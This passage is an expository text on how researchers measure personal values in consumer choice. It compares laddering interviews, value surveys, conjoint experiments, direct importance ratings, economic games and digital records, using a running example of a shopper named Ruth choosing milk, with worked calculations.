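People also have an audience in laddering interviews and surveys. Ruth told an interviewer that it was her job to see that her children eat well, but she might have put it differently to a friend who buys the cheapest milk. An anonymous questionnaire reduces the pressure to look good but doesn't remove it, since people can still want to look good to themselves. So some disagreement between a person's ladder and survey scores may come from who they think is listening.

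### What free text shares with laddering and what it lacks

Like laddering, essays and chats depend on which values come to mind, and people's words must then be translated into values. The low correlations in these studies suggest that this translation can lose a great deal, whether a coder, a dictionary or a language model does it.

But the essays started from the values themselves, so if Ruth wrote that family matters most to her, her essay would not show whether family has anything to do with milk. Also, nobody keeps asking "why" in essays and chats, so "I work hard" stays as ambiguous as the farmers' "earn a living".

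People sometimes give their reasons without being asked. Participant Z works hard and earns money honestly "so that I may live a healthy and normal life", which is a short means–end chain. The meaning extraction method loses this connection because its software first removes function words such as "so" and "that". A language model could keep the connection and ask about it. Researchers could test whether this helps by having a chatbot like Day ask a random half of its users why the things they mention are important to them. If the values inferred for that half matched their surveys better than the other half's did, repeatedly asking why would be bringing out something that ordinary conversation leaves out.

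## Values compared with choices in conjoint experiments

In the comparisons so far, people have described their values or reasons, in words or on a scale. In a conjoint experiment, Ruth only rates milks. A researcher can estimate part-worths from her ratings, but these don't show why she wants each feature. A laddering interviewer asks her why, so it may be better to combine the two methods than to choose between them.

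### Two shoppers with the same part-worth

A conjoint analysis usually assumes that a person's liking for a product is the sum of what its features contribute:

U = Σₖ βₖxₖ

U, the utility, is how much the person likes the product. The number xₖ describes feature k, and βₖ is that feature's part-worth. For Ruth's eight milks, x is 1 for organic, the lower price and glass, and −1 for conventional, the higher price and carton. Her part-worths are then 1.5 for organic, 1.0 for the lower price and 0.5 for glass, and her average rating is 5.5. For the cheaper organic milk in glass, the formula gives 5.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 8.5, and she rated it 9. The formula comes within half a point of all eight ratings, so it describes her judgements well, but none of its numbers measures one of her values.

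Means–end theory offers a way to get from features to values. If people want a feature only because it serves their values, its part-worth should be:

βₖ = Σᵥ aₖᵥwᵥ

Here aₖᵥ is how far the person believes that feature k serves value v, and wᵥ is the weight she gives that value. The belief covers all the steps in a ladder between the feature and the value. In an example from *A Means-End Analysis of Linkages*, a driver wants high horsepower because it lets her drive fast, and driving fast gives her a feeling of excitement. She has to believe both links for horsepower to serve excitement.

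Now suppose that Ruth buys organic milk only for the sake of health, and her neighbour only for the sake of nature. With beliefs and weights on a scale from 0 to 1, their part-worths could be:

| | Reason for buying organic | Belief that organic serves it (a) | Weight of the value (w) | Part-worth of organic (a × w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Health | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Neighbour | Nature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

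If they agree about price and packaging too, Ruth and her neighbour will respond the same way to every milk in the experiment. Asking them to judge a hundred more milks would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4, but it would not show which value it comes from or how it divides into belief and weight.

The difference matters when their beliefs change. Suppose both women read a convincing report that organic milk is no healthier than ordinary milk, and Ruth's belief falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Her part-worth for organic drops to 0.1, while her neighbour's stays at 0.4. A dairy that expected both women to respond in the same way would be wrong about one of them.

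Adding features to the experiment can help, but only if the researcher knows the respondent's beliefs. Suppose Ruth cares about health and nature. She believes that organic milk serves health (0.8) and nature (0.5), and that a glass bottle serves only nature (0.5). The experiment gives a part-worth of 0.5 for organic and 0.1 for glass. The weight of nature must then be 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, so nature accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the part-worth of organic. The other 0.4 comes from health, whose weight must be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. On these figures, health matters 2.5 times as much to Ruth as nature.

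A mistake about Ruth's beliefs could reverse this result. If she thinks a glass bottle does half as much for nature as assumed (0.25), the weight of nature doubles to 0.4, and the weight of health falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. Nature then comes first, even though her choices are the same.

Each feature provides one equation and each value is one unknown, so an experiment with three features can't determine the weights of Schwartz's ten values, even if the researcher knows every belief perfectly. Lee and colleagues' best–worst task avoids this problem because people choose among the values themselves, but those choices don't show why anyone buys organic milk.

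### What ladders can add to the part-worths

Ruth's ladder led from organic to her children's health, and nature didn't come up. A researcher with both the ladder and the conjoint results would know roughly how much organic matters to her and have some evidence of why.

Hartl (2006), in *Consumer Perception and Decision Behaviour*, proposed a statistical model that would use both kinds of data at once. It sorts people into segments that nobody observes directly, using their choices and the means–end links that they report. Suppose there are two equally large segments, one concerned with health and the other with nature, and people in both choose organic milk 70% of the time. In the health segment 90% of people report a link from organic to health, and in the nature segment 20% do. Ruth chooses organic and reports the link. The model multiplies the probabilities for each segment:

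- Health segment: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315
- Nature segment: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07

Her chance of belonging to the health segment is therefore 0.315 ÷ 0.385, or about 82%. Her choice alone would have left it at 50%.

Hartl presented the model as a plan for future research and reported no data. Hartl wrote that means–end theory at the time described how people connect products with values but did not explain how these connections affect decisions. The only test Hartl cites is a 1994 study by Bagozzi and Dabholkar, which used regression to relate particular links to consumers' behaviour.

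Ladders are also an imperfect source for the beliefs in the formula. A ladder shows that Ruth makes a link but not how strong it is, and the glass bottle example shows that the strength can decide which value comes first. What she mentions also depends on what she cares about. She may be certain that organic farming helps nature but never say so, because nature matters little to her. A researcher who took her silence to mean that she sees no connection would put the wrong belief into the formula. The grids of the association pattern technique suit this purpose better, because she can tick that organic farming protects nature whether or not she cares about nature.

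Grunert and Bech-Larsen (2005), in *Explaining choice option attractiveness by beliefs elicited by the laddering method*, used laddering to elicit beliefs that might explain how attractive people find the options. A researcher can assess such explanations by adding one level of the ladder at a time. The researcher first predicts people's ratings of the milks from the features alone, then adds the consequences people associate with those features, then the values, and checks whether the predictions improve at each stage.

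But the value level could fail this test even if values were behind every choice. Under the means–end formula, Ruth's part-worth for organic already contains the weights of all the values that organic serves, so adding her values to a model that includes her own part-worths can't improve its predictions of her ratings. Values can improve predictions of ratings in the experiment only when the model gives everyone the same part-worths, because they can then explain why Ruth cares more about organic than someone else does. Values could also help predict how she would respond to a feature that was not in the experiment. If Ruth cares about animals, a researcher might predict that she would pay more for milk from cows that graze outdoors.

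The thesis *Perceived Food Quality and Healthiness* (Krystallis Krontalis, 2001) used both laddering and conjoint analysis to study what Greek consumers look for in good olive oil and what they think of schemes that guarantee its quality. The laddering stage, with 40 people, linked features of the oil to personal values. The conjoint stage then estimated how much different features mattered, divided consumers into five segments, and simulated how consumers would choose between competing oils. The thesis treats one of the segments as the target for high-quality oil.

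Krystallis Krontalis says the conjoint stage was meant to "quantitatively prove" what the laddering stage had found. It can do this only for the product features at the bottom of each ladder. If people will pay more for oil with a quality guarantee, this supports ladders that begin with such a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether they want it for their health, out of loyalty to Greek farmers or because they enjoy serving good food. The coders had sorted people's answers into 42 groups of values and 54 groups of consequences, far more than the number of features anyone could judge in one conjoint task. Many different combinations of those values would therefore fit the part-worths equally well.

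### Estimating part-worths from reasons alone

A researcher can try to work out people's part-worths from the reasons they give, instead of working from choices towards reasons. In *Decomposing the Utility of Complex Alternatives from Mental Representation of Decisions* (2014), Dellaert, Arentze and colleagues did this for a shopping trip. They asked 594 Dutch adults to imagine that they had just moved to a new city and had to buy groceries on a working day. Participants planned where to shop (a supermarket, a corner store or an open-air market), when to go (at lunch, straight after work or in the evening) and how to travel (by bicycle, bus or car). In an online questionnaire in the style of a laddering interview, they then reported which features of these options they had considered and which benefits they connected with those features. They chose from lists that the researchers had compiled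 from six interviews and a pilot study of 139 people.

The model behind the estimates starts from the idea that thinking takes effort. People consider a feature and its benefit only if this is likely to help them choose well enough to justify the effort. The gain from considering a chain has three factors:

gain = importance of the benefit × strength of the link from feature to benefit × strength of the link from decision to feature

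Suppose that an easy shopping trip has an importance of 0.5 to Ruth, that crowding affects ease with a strength of 0.6, and that the choice of shop affects crowding with a strength of 0.8. The gain from thinking about crowding is the product of these numbers, 0.24. If the mental effort required is 0.2, she will think about crowding when she chooses a shop. If ease had an importance of only 0.3, the gain would be about 0.14 and she wouldn't think about crowding.

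In a laddering interview, a person may leave out a reason because she doesn't care about the benefit, because she doesn't believe the feature provides it, or because the options in front of her hardly differ in that respect. Nature might be missing from Ruth's ladder for any of these reasons, or because she forgot to mention it.

Dellaert and colleagues used the chains that people reported to estimate the importance of each benefit and the strength of each link. To calculate a feature's part-worth, they multiplied the importance of each benefit by the strength of its link to the feature and added up the results. This is the means–end formula from the start of this section, with benefits such as saving time in place of values. Each link also needs a plus or minus sign, because a mention shows that a feature matters but not whether people want more or less of it. The researcher can usually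 supply the sign from common knowledge, for example that a longer journey doesn't save time.

Beliefs and weights can trade off against each other here as well. If every link to saving time were twice as strong and saving time were half as important, the part-worths would be the same. Dellaert and colleagues therefore rescaled the links so that those leading to each benefit add up to one. Comparing the benefits requires some rule like this, but the rule is a convention that researchers can't infer from the data. Rescaling also changed the order of the benefits by estimated importance.

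The most valuable benefits were saving time, easy travel, relaxation, easy shopping and the pleasure of shopping. Among the features, crowding in the store ranked first, followed by travel time, road congestion, flexible departure times and how easy the store was to reach. These results are plausible for people who have to fit grocery shopping around an eight-hour working day.

The evidence that the model fits is weaker than it appears. Dellaert and colleagues recorded whether each person had each of 196 possible chains, and used the model to predict these answers. They report an adjusted rho-square of 0.436, meaning the model closed about 44% of the gap between a baseline model and perfect prediction, after adjusting for its complexity. However, the baseline did about as badly as tossing a coin for every chain, which would give the average person 98 chains. Few people are likely to have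 98 separate lines of thought about buying groceries, so a model could easily beat this baseline just by giving most chains a low probability.

A more important limitation is that the study recorded no choices. The fit shows how well the model predicts which reasons people report, not where they would shop. To test the part-worths, a researcher could give the same people a conjoint task with shops that differ in crowding, distance and parking, and compare the two sets of estimates. Dellaert and colleagues designed the method for cases where a conjoint task is difficult, such as hospitals and shopping centres, which rarely change and are hard to describe by a short list of features. But researchers need to check the method against choices at least once before they can trust it in those cases.

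Dellaert and colleagues also left values out of the study because they considered a person's values stable across decisions. If so, values can't explain why Ruth thinks about crowding on one trip and price on another, but they could explain why she and her neighbour think about different things on the same trip.

### Asking people which features matter

A simpler method than either of these is to ask people directly how important each feature is. Researchers have often doubted the answers, because people can easily say that everything is important. *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) compared direct questions with conjoint tasks in a study of digital cameras. The comparison covers only features, but it bears on whether people can report their own priorities.

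The participants, mostly students, first ranked two sets of four imaginary cameras. Each camera had 12 features, including price, resolution, zoom and battery life. Netzer and Srinivasan then measured the participants' preferences and used them to predict which camera each person had ranked first.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three measurement tasks. In two of them, people rated how desirable each version of a feature was, then how important it was to get the best version instead of the worst. Part-worths can be calculated from these ratings alone, so the researchers also treated the ratings as a separate method. People then compared 21 pairs of partly described cameras, as in a conjoint experiment. A computer chose each pair based on their earlier answers, and the two tasks differed only in how it did this.

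The third group never compared cameras during the measurement. They rated the versions of each feature, ranked the 12 features by importance, and then divided 100 points between two features at a time. Someone who cared three times as much about a better zoom as about a longer warranty would give 75 points to the zoom and 25 to the warranty. The results were:

| Method | People | Favourite camera predicted correctly | Average error in predicted share of first choices |
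|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking features and dividing points | 52 | 61% | 6.7 points |
| Importance ratings alone | 99 | 45% | 8.2 points |
| Ratings plus conjoint pairs (fast polyhedral method) | 50 | 44% | 9.6 points |
| Ratings plus conjoint pairs (adaptive conjoint analysis) | 49 | 40% | 11.3 points |

Guessing would have predicted 25% of choices correctly. Adding the 21 conjoint comparisons to the ratings did not improve predictions of individual choices. Accuracy fell slightly, but the declines were not statistically significant. People's direct statements about which features mattered to them gave the best predictions.

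Those statements were probably better because people had to make trade-offs. Ranking the features and dividing 100 points just once, between the most and least important, was enough to predict 52% of the favourites. The estimated importance of the features also varied about twice as much in this group as with plain ratings. Similarly, rankings had separated the American parents' priorities more clearly than ratings had.

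In a second study, 193 people chose among laptops with 14 features, and the method again predicted their choices better than adaptive conjoint analysis. Neither study shows that conjoint experiments are generally worse than direct questions. People find it hard to judge products with so many features at once, so these conjoint tasks showed only two or three features at a time. Ruth's eight milks differed in only three ways, so she could easily consider all three at once. The choices used to test the predictions were also hypothetical, so the study can't show which method best predicts what people buy.

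The wording of the importance questions may also have helped. Netzer and Srinivasan asked about a definite improvement, such as paying $200 for a camera instead of $500. Price would matter much less if the choice were between $200 and $210. Value surveys don't define the stakes in this way. When Ruth rates "protecting the environment" on the SVS, nobody tells her how much protection is on offer or what she would have to give up for it. Her rating may therefore be a poor estimate of how much weight she gives nature when choosing between two cartons of milk.

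### When part-worths depend on the person and the task

Researchers who use the utility formulas assume that a person has one set of part-worths and adds them up. If a different way of asking changes the part-worths, the values derived from them will change too.

*Consumer Weighting of Hedonic and Utilitarian Dimensions Across Judgments* (Smarandescu and Wedell, 2007) examines how people weigh practical features against enjoyable ones when they say how much they like a product, choose between products or set a price. When the trade-off between the features was small, people gave practical features more weight in judgements of liking than in choices or prices. As the trade-offs became smaller, people gave enjoyable features more weight in choices and prices.

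For Ruth, this could mean that a low price counts for more when she rates milks from 0 to 10, and a creamy taste counts for more when she picks one. A researcher might then conclude from her ratings that she values thrift, but from her choices that she values pleasure. Her values are unlikely to change between the two tasks. The conclusions differ because the means–end formula has no term for the effect of the question, so every change in a part-worth is interpreted as a change in a belief or a value.

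Some people may not judge products by adding up their features. *A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values and the value‐attitude‐behaviour system* reports a survey about people's values, the kind of meaning they look for in products and how they prefer to judge products. People who favoured instrumental values, the ways of behaving on Rokeach's list, tended to care about a product's practical uses and to judge it feature by feature. Those who favoured terminal values, the end states on his list, were more interested in what a product symbolizes and preferred to judge it by their overall feeling.

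This result complicates combining laddering with conjoint analysis. The top of a ladder is usually a terminal value, but the people who care most about terminal values may be the least likely to judge products in the way that conjoint analysis assumes. Suppose a shopper likes organic milk in glass bottles because the combination reminds him of his grandparents' farm. Neither feature matters much to him without the other, so separate part-worths for organic and glass would misrepresent his judgement. A researcher could add a term for the combination, but would need to know in advance which combinations matter. The survey relied on people's own reports of how they judge products, though, and these may be inaccurate.

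### General values in a concrete conflict

The studies of cameras and groceries did not measure values. *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues* (Heath, 2004), a dissertation from the University of Victoria in Canada, comes closer to the main question because it compared people's scores on a value survey with their judgements of particular cases. It examined whether the order of a person's values stays the same across situations, as researchers had usually assumed.

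Heath surveyed 225 residents of Victoria in one study and 284 in another. Participants filled in the SVS, which provided general ratings for protecting the environment and pursuing economic gain. They also read about a realistic local issue in which the two goals conflicted, and rated the importance of each goal in several versions of it. The versions differed in whether the participant's own interests were at stake, what other people approved of and how soon the environmental damage would occur. The second study also varied how soon the economic gain would come.

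This resembles a conjoint experiment with situations in place of products. Heath systematically varied the features of the situation and estimated how much each one changed people's judgements. However, people judged the importance of two values directly, so Heath did not need to infer the values from a preference for something else.

The situation did affect the ratings. The timing of the environmental damage had the largest effect, followed by self-interest and then other people's approval. Approval made no difference in the first study, where people decided in private, but it did in the second, where they decided in public. Heath reasonably attributes this change to the audience, but the second study also used a different environmental issue and different people, so the audience may not have been the only cause.

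People who had rated a value highly on the SVS also tended to rate it highly in the concrete conflict, and changes in the situation affected their ratings less. People who had rated neither value highly varied most in their judgements, while those who clearly preferred one value to the other were more consistent. Heath concludes that general values provide a framework within which judgements vary from case to case.

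This evidence suggests that a survey score is a useful but incomplete guide to a concrete decision, and a better one for people with strong priorities. If Ruth gives protecting the environment a 7 on the SVS, a researcher can be fairly confident that she will consider it important in a dispute over a new housing estate. If she gives both the environment and economic gain a 3, her position may depend on whether the estate would lower the value of her house.

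The rating scale could explain part of this pattern, though. Someone who rates the environment near the top of the scale in one situation has little room to rate it higher in another, so her answers will look stable, while someone who starts in the middle can move in either direction. Asking people to rank the two goals or choose between them would reduce this problem, because their answers could change even if they considered both goals very important.

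Some people did consider both values very important. Heath had predicted that they would feel torn and so pay close attention to the situation, but they mostly followed their concern for the environment, even though they had given the two values equal scores on the survey. This may be because people find it easier to defend the environment than to defend making money, particularly in a questionnaire about environmental issues. The scores may also have been equal only because both were near the top of the scale. If so, asking people to rank the two values might have revealed a preference.

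The general ratings and the judgements of each situation came from the same questionnaire, which probably made them more alike. A person who has just rated protecting the environment as a supreme guiding principle may want to be consistent a few pages later. Both measures also use the same method, asking people to rate the importance of values. Agreement between Ruth's SVS score and her choices among milks would be stronger evidence, because she could make those choices without thinking about her values.

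It is also unclear whether the situations changed people's values or only their beliefs about what was at stake. When damage is imminent, a person may see the same project as a greater threat to nature while caring about nature as much as before. In the means–end formula, this would raise the belief a without changing the weight w. She might still rate the environment as more important, since "important" can mean either that she cares a great deal or that a great deal depends on this decision. A researcher could ask people both how important the environment is and how much damage they expect in each situation. If the importance ratings no longer varied with the timing among people who expected the same damage, the situation would have changed their expectations and not the order of their values.

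## Values compared with what people actually do

Ruth never has to pay for the milks she rates in a conjoint task, so her ordinary behaviour seems a more serious test of her values. But researchers use "behaviour" for three kinds of evidence, which can differ: what people say they do, what others say they do, and records of what they did. Ruth may say that she buys organic milk most weeks. Her sister, who has seen inside the fridge, may put it at half the time. The supermarket's loyalty-card records may show organic milk in 19 of 52 weekly shops.

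Each kind of evidence can mislead. Ruth's report depends on her memory, as did the essays Boyd and colleagues collected about people's past week, and it comes from the same person who filled in the value survey. Her sister sees only part of her life and already has an opinion of her. The loyalty card does not record the milk Ruth buys at the corner shop or the shopping from weeks when her husband uses his own card.

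Most of the research compares behaviour with value surveys, so it is only indirect evidence about laddering.

### What people report and what others see

Bardi and Schwartz's *Values and Behavior* (2003) used three studies to test whether each of Schwartz's ten values is related to the everyday behaviours that express it. The relation was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. A high stimulation score would therefore be a fairly good sign that Ruth seeks out new experiences more than most people do, but a high benevolence score would be only weak evidence that she helps people more than her neighbours do.

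The behaviours were also structured in a similar way to the values. Stimulation and self-direction are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and conformity is on the opposite side. People who often do exciting things should therefore also tend to act independently and defer to others less often. Bardi and Schwartz argue that the conflicts and compatibilities in the theory of values can explain this shared structure.

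In a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book *Values and Behavior* (2017), the psychologist Ronald Fischer points out that people's values correlate more weakly with other people's reports of their behaviour than with their own reports. One explanation is that self-reports exaggerate the link. Someone who has just described herself as adventurous may remember her adventures more easily, or may want to seem consistent. But observers also miss things. A friend may not know how often someone studies late at night before exams or lends things to neighbours, which are typical questions in these studies.

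Observers aren't fully independent either. Fischer notes that people tend to choose friends who share their values, and this can bias how those friends judge value-related behaviour. Observers who think well of someone can also rate them higher on everything, as Kelley and Krey's schoolchildren did when rating their classmates. The true link between values and behaviour may therefore be weaker than self-reports suggest but stronger than observers' reports do, though not necessarily halfway between them.

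In 2013, Boer and Fischer tried to measure the link between values and behaviour with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They found too few studies that had examined the same behaviour repeatedly, so they analysed the relation between values and attitudes instead. Attitudes and intentions are poor substitutes for behaviour. Fischer cites a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran in which intentions and behaviour correlated at only 0.18 across 47 experimental tests. In research on physical activity, 46% of 3,899 people didn't follow through on their intentions.

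A single correlation may also hide differences between people. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, propose that the link between a value and behaviour is stronger among people who consider the value more important. They tested this with quantile correlations, which can differ between the low and high ends of a scale. The idea is plausible, because if Ruth rates stimulation at 1 and her neighbour rates it at 2, neither has much reason to go skydiving, and the difference in their scores should hardly affect what they do. A difference between 5 and 6 could matter more. Similarly, Heath's participants made more consistent judgements when they had strong priorities.

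### Why norms weaken some of the links

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain the differences between values. If everyone around Ruth expects people to help a sick colleague, most people will help, including those who care little about benevolence, so their behaviour reflects the norm more than their values.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of 100 office workers score high on benevolence and half score low, and that 95 of them help the colleague. The correlation will be highest if all five who refuse have low scores:

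| | Helps | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| High benevolence | 50 | 0 |
| Low benevolence | 45 | 5 |

Even then, the correlation between scoring high and helping is only 0.23. It would have been 1 if the 50 people with high scores had helped and nobody else had. So the correlation for benevolence can be weak even if values matter a great deal to the few people who are free, or willing, to break the norm.

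The link is strong for tradition even though customs are norms too. People in a mixed society belong to groups with different customs, and many belong to none with strict ones. Religious practice varies widely among them, so it can correlate with how much they value tradition. In a meta-analysis of 8,551 people in 15 countries, Saroglou and others found that religious people gave more importance to tradition and much less to hedonism. Religious practice probably contributed to the strong link in Bardi and Schwartz's studies, though the meta-analysis doesn't prove this.

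Norms should also affect some people more than others. The University of Helsinki's *Self presentation and values*, a research group's summary of its work, reports that values predict both altruism as described by peers and decisions in economic games. It adds that the strength of these links depends on how much people conform to social norms. If Bardi and Schwartz are right, the links should be weakest among people who conform the most.

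### Games with money

Economic games avoid several of these problems because the researcher records every decision. In one common type, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The researcher increases the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money. All the players have the same options and the same stake, so nobody fails to contribute for lack of opportunity.

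According to Fischer's chapter in Roccas and Sagiv, researchers have systematically studied the link between values and actual behaviour only in games. People who value universalism make more decisions that benefit others in these games, and Fischer calls this moderately strong association the only reliable effect across a large number of studies. The evidence for benevolence is less consistent, though Sagiv and Roccas's own chapter cites a 2011 study in which it also predicted how much people contributed.

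These results show that people's answers to value surveys are related to what they do, at least for universalism. The results are less informative about grocery shopping, because a player knows the game is about sharing, while Ruth can buy milk without thinking about her values. Her income also affects her shopping in a way it doesn't affect a game played with the researcher's money.

### Predicting values from digital records

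Phones and computers record people's behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) recruited 7,633 Americans who filled in the PVQ and agreed to share a month of data. Of these, 5,008 shared the websites they visited on a desktop computer, and 2,625 shared the websites and apps they used on a phone. The researchers stored only the name of each site, so they knew someone had visited Wikipedia but not which article they read.

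Kalimeri and colleagues divided people into a high and a low half on each value. They trained software on four-fifths of the people to predict which half each person was in from the sites and apps they used, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a random person from the high half than to a random person from the low half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

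For each value, the table shows the highest AUROC across the four datasets (desktop browsing, phone browsing, apps, and phone browsing with apps) next to Bardi and Schwartz's conclusion.

| Value | Link with everyday behaviour (Bardi and Schwartz) | AUROC from digital records (Kalimeri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | 0.58 |
| Tradition | Strong | 0.60 |
| Universalism | Moderate | 0.62 |
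| Hedonism | Moderate | 0.60 |
| Power | Moderate | 0.58 |
| Self-direction | Moderate | 0.57 |
| Achievement | Marginal | 0.59 |
| Conformity | Marginal | 0.59 |
| Security | Marginal | 0.58 |
| Benevolence | Marginal | 0.56 |

The average AUROC is about 0.59, which is slightly inflated because it uses the best of four results. If the software's scores and the survey scores are roughly bell-shaped, 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.2, close to the average of 0.16 that Ponizovskiy and colleagues found between essays and the SVS. The same software predicted people's gender with an AUROC of 0.90, so the records contained plenty of information about people, but not much about their values.

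The values strongly linked to behaviour in Bardi and Schwartz's studies were hardly easier to predict from website visits than the others. This doesn't contradict their results, because Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviours that express each value, whereas most people don't visit a website to express anything.

Some of the software's clues made sense. Using a Bible app counted towards high conformity, and using the Fox News app counted towards low universalism. Other clues are hard to interpret, such as using eBay, which counted towards low benevolence, and using a weather app, which counted towards high benevolence. Even if such clues improved the predictions, they wouldn't show that people use these apps because of their values.

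Age may explain part of the software's limited success. Using Snapchat was the strongest predictor both of valuing openness to change and of being aged 18 to 24. If young people tend to value openness more, the software could predict openness just from signs of age. To test this, a researcher would need to check whether the records predict values better than age and gender alone do.

Two earlier studies that Kalimeri and colleagues cite also had little success in predicting values, one from Facebook "Likes" and the other from the words people used on social media. Newer software might do better, especially with full web addresses or a longer record, but the researchers' checks suggest that more data of the same kind would add little. Among 1,210 people who had each visited at least 200 sites, using more than about 40 sites per person made little difference to accuracy.

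### Surveys and food purchases

Food researchers often say they are studying purchases when they have measured something else. In *Human Values and Consumer Preferences for Extrinsic Credence Attributes*, Fitzsimmons, Colantuoni and colleagues (2014) set out to compare people's values with their purchases of new potatoes. Credence attributes are features, such as organic production, that buyers can't check even after eating the food. The researchers surveyed 1,009 people in Germany and 1,004 in Italy, and measured their values with the 21-portrait PVQ.

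The potato purchases were hypothetical, however. Each person saw five sets of four labelled products and chose one product from each set, or none. The labels varied in price, country of origin, production method, packaging, and whether they carried a carbon footprint logo or a logo for fair pay and safe working conditions. Fitzsimmons and colleagues expected people who valued benevolence, universalism and security to prefer the ethical and carbon logos. A match between values and choices would support this expectation, but it wouldn't show that anyone pays more for these logos in a shop.

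Respondents to the survey also reported how often their household bought new potatoes, and more than half in both countries said less than once a month. Many of them therefore had little experience of choosing between new potatoes, so their choices of label may be a poor guide to what they would do in a shop.

People also chose potatoes before answering the PVQ, so a wish to be consistent may have made their answers match their choices, as it may have in Heath's study. A researcher could avoid this by measuring values some weeks before or after the choices and using till receipts instead of labels.

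### Laddered values and real purchases

Researchers often choose interviewees who have already bought the product, as in the study of customers at organic shops in Germany and Thailand. Their ladders show how they explain their purchases. But if 60% of organic buyers mention health, that doesn't show that health leads people to buy organic, because 60% of conventional buyers might mention it too.

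Comparing buyers with non-buyers helps with this problem. Leduc and colleagues' study of conventional and organic farmers allows a similar comparison among producers, for whom the farming system is a real and costly choice. In Ireland, both groups stressed profits, so a concern with profits can't by itself explain why some farmers there went organic.

Suppose that researchers interview 100 people who buy organic milk and 100 who don't, and that health is at the top of the ladder for 60 buyers and 40 non-buyers. This would be evidence that health and buying organic go together. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that 60% of people with health on their ladders buy organic milk. The researchers chose to interview equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers. If only 10% of all shoppers buy organic, then:

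- Buyers with health on their ladders: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of shoppers
- Non-buyers with health on their ladders: 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% of shoppers

Only 6 of every 42 shoppers who mention health, or about 14%, would be organic buyers. A marketer who knew only that Ruth's ladder ended in health should still expect her to buy conventional milk.

The two groups' ladders may also differ because they start from different product features. Ruth's ladder starts from her preference for organic milk and is likely to lead to health or nature. A non-buyer's ladder may start from a low price and lead to having money left for the family. The non-buyer might have mentioned health as readily as Ruth did if the interviewer had asked him about organic milk. Interviewers should therefore ask both groups about the same features, including those of products they don't buy.

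A comparison made after the purchase also can't show whether the value or the purchase came first. Ruth may have bought organic milk because she cared about health, or because the shop ran out of her usual brand, and found reasons later. Interviewing shoppers first and then recording their purchases for several months would be better. The best evidence would come from products that separate the reasons. If the shop introduces a milk that is better for wildlife but no healthier, the neighbour whose ladder ended in nature should switch to it more readily than Ruth. If the neighbour doesn't switch, even though she can afford the milk and believes the claim, her ladder was a poor guide to her choices.

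### The argument that behaviour is the true test

Many people would say that if Ruth's survey scores and her shopping disagree, the shopping reveals what she really values. Roccas and Sagiv acknowledge that researchers and laypeople often wonder whether statements about values are "cheap talk". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

- People are motivated to act on their values, and more strongly on the important ones.
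- They have options that would serve each of their values.
- They choose by weighing those values, and not from habit or in a moment of weakness.
- An observer can tell which value a choice serves.
- Choices cost something and words are free, so people have less reason to fake their choices.
- Therefore, when words and choices disagree, the choices are the better evidence of what a person values.

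Cost is a good reason to trust choices over ratings, since Ruth can rate protecting the environment at 7 for free but pays 60 cents more each time she buys organic milk. However, people also spend money or effort to make a good impression. A shopper may buy organic milk because a friend is with her, and an employee may help a colleague because the office is watching. Even sincere choices can be ambiguous. Ruth and her neighbour give organic milk the same part-worth for different reasons.

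Income is a more serious difficulty because it affects what people can do about values that they share. The most that someone will pay for a feature depends on how much she wants it and on how much money matters to her:

highest premium = desire for the feature ÷ importance of one euro

If Ruth's desire for organic milk is 0.9 and the importance of a euro to her is 1, she will pay up to 90 cents extra. A student with the same desire, but for whom a euro matters twice as much, will pay up to 45 cents. When organic milk costs 60 cents more, Ruth buys it and the student doesn't. A researcher who inferred their values from their receipts would conclude that the student cares less about health or nature. Digital records may mislead in the same way, because the software in Kalimeri and colleagues' study predicted people's wealth (0.66) better than any of their ten values.

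The student gives up organic milk to pay the rent, so someone who defends the argument could reply that values are relative and that he values other things more. This is true in a sense, but Ruth pays her rent too. The difference between them is how much money they have left afterwards, which isn't one of their values.

The option that would reveal a value may not be available. If the only shop in Ruth's village doesn't stock organic milk, her receipts don't show whether she would buy it. Threats and shortages seem to limit people's choices in a similar way on a larger scale. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Fischer and Boer found that values were more strongly related to personality traits in places with fewer ecological, financial and institutional threats. This fits the idea that people express their values more when they have more freedom, but the support is indirect because questionnaires about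 traits don't record behaviour.

A habitual choice may not reflect the person's present values. Ruth, for example, may start buying organic milk when her first child is born and keep buying it for years without reconsidering. Her receipts would then reflect that original decision. If she later stopped caring whether milk was organic, she might still buy it until something interrupted her routine, such as the shop moving its shelves.

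Whether people's actions reveal their values depends on what "values" means. A man might smoke every day, yet say that health matters more to him than pleasure and wish he could stop. If "values" means whatever moves people to act, his smoking shows that he values pleasure more. If it means what people consider worth pursuing, his smoking may show only that weakness of will keeps him from living up to his values.

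Research on values mostly uses the second meaning, as Schwartz's definition does. Roccas and Sagiv found that participants expressed almost no wish to change their values, and saw them as closer to their ideal selves than their personality traits were. The smoker wants to change, so his craving is unlike a value in this respect. Someone who thinks behaviour reveals people's values can insist on the first meaning, but then the smoker's receipts don't prove his survey answers wrong, because the survey measured something else.

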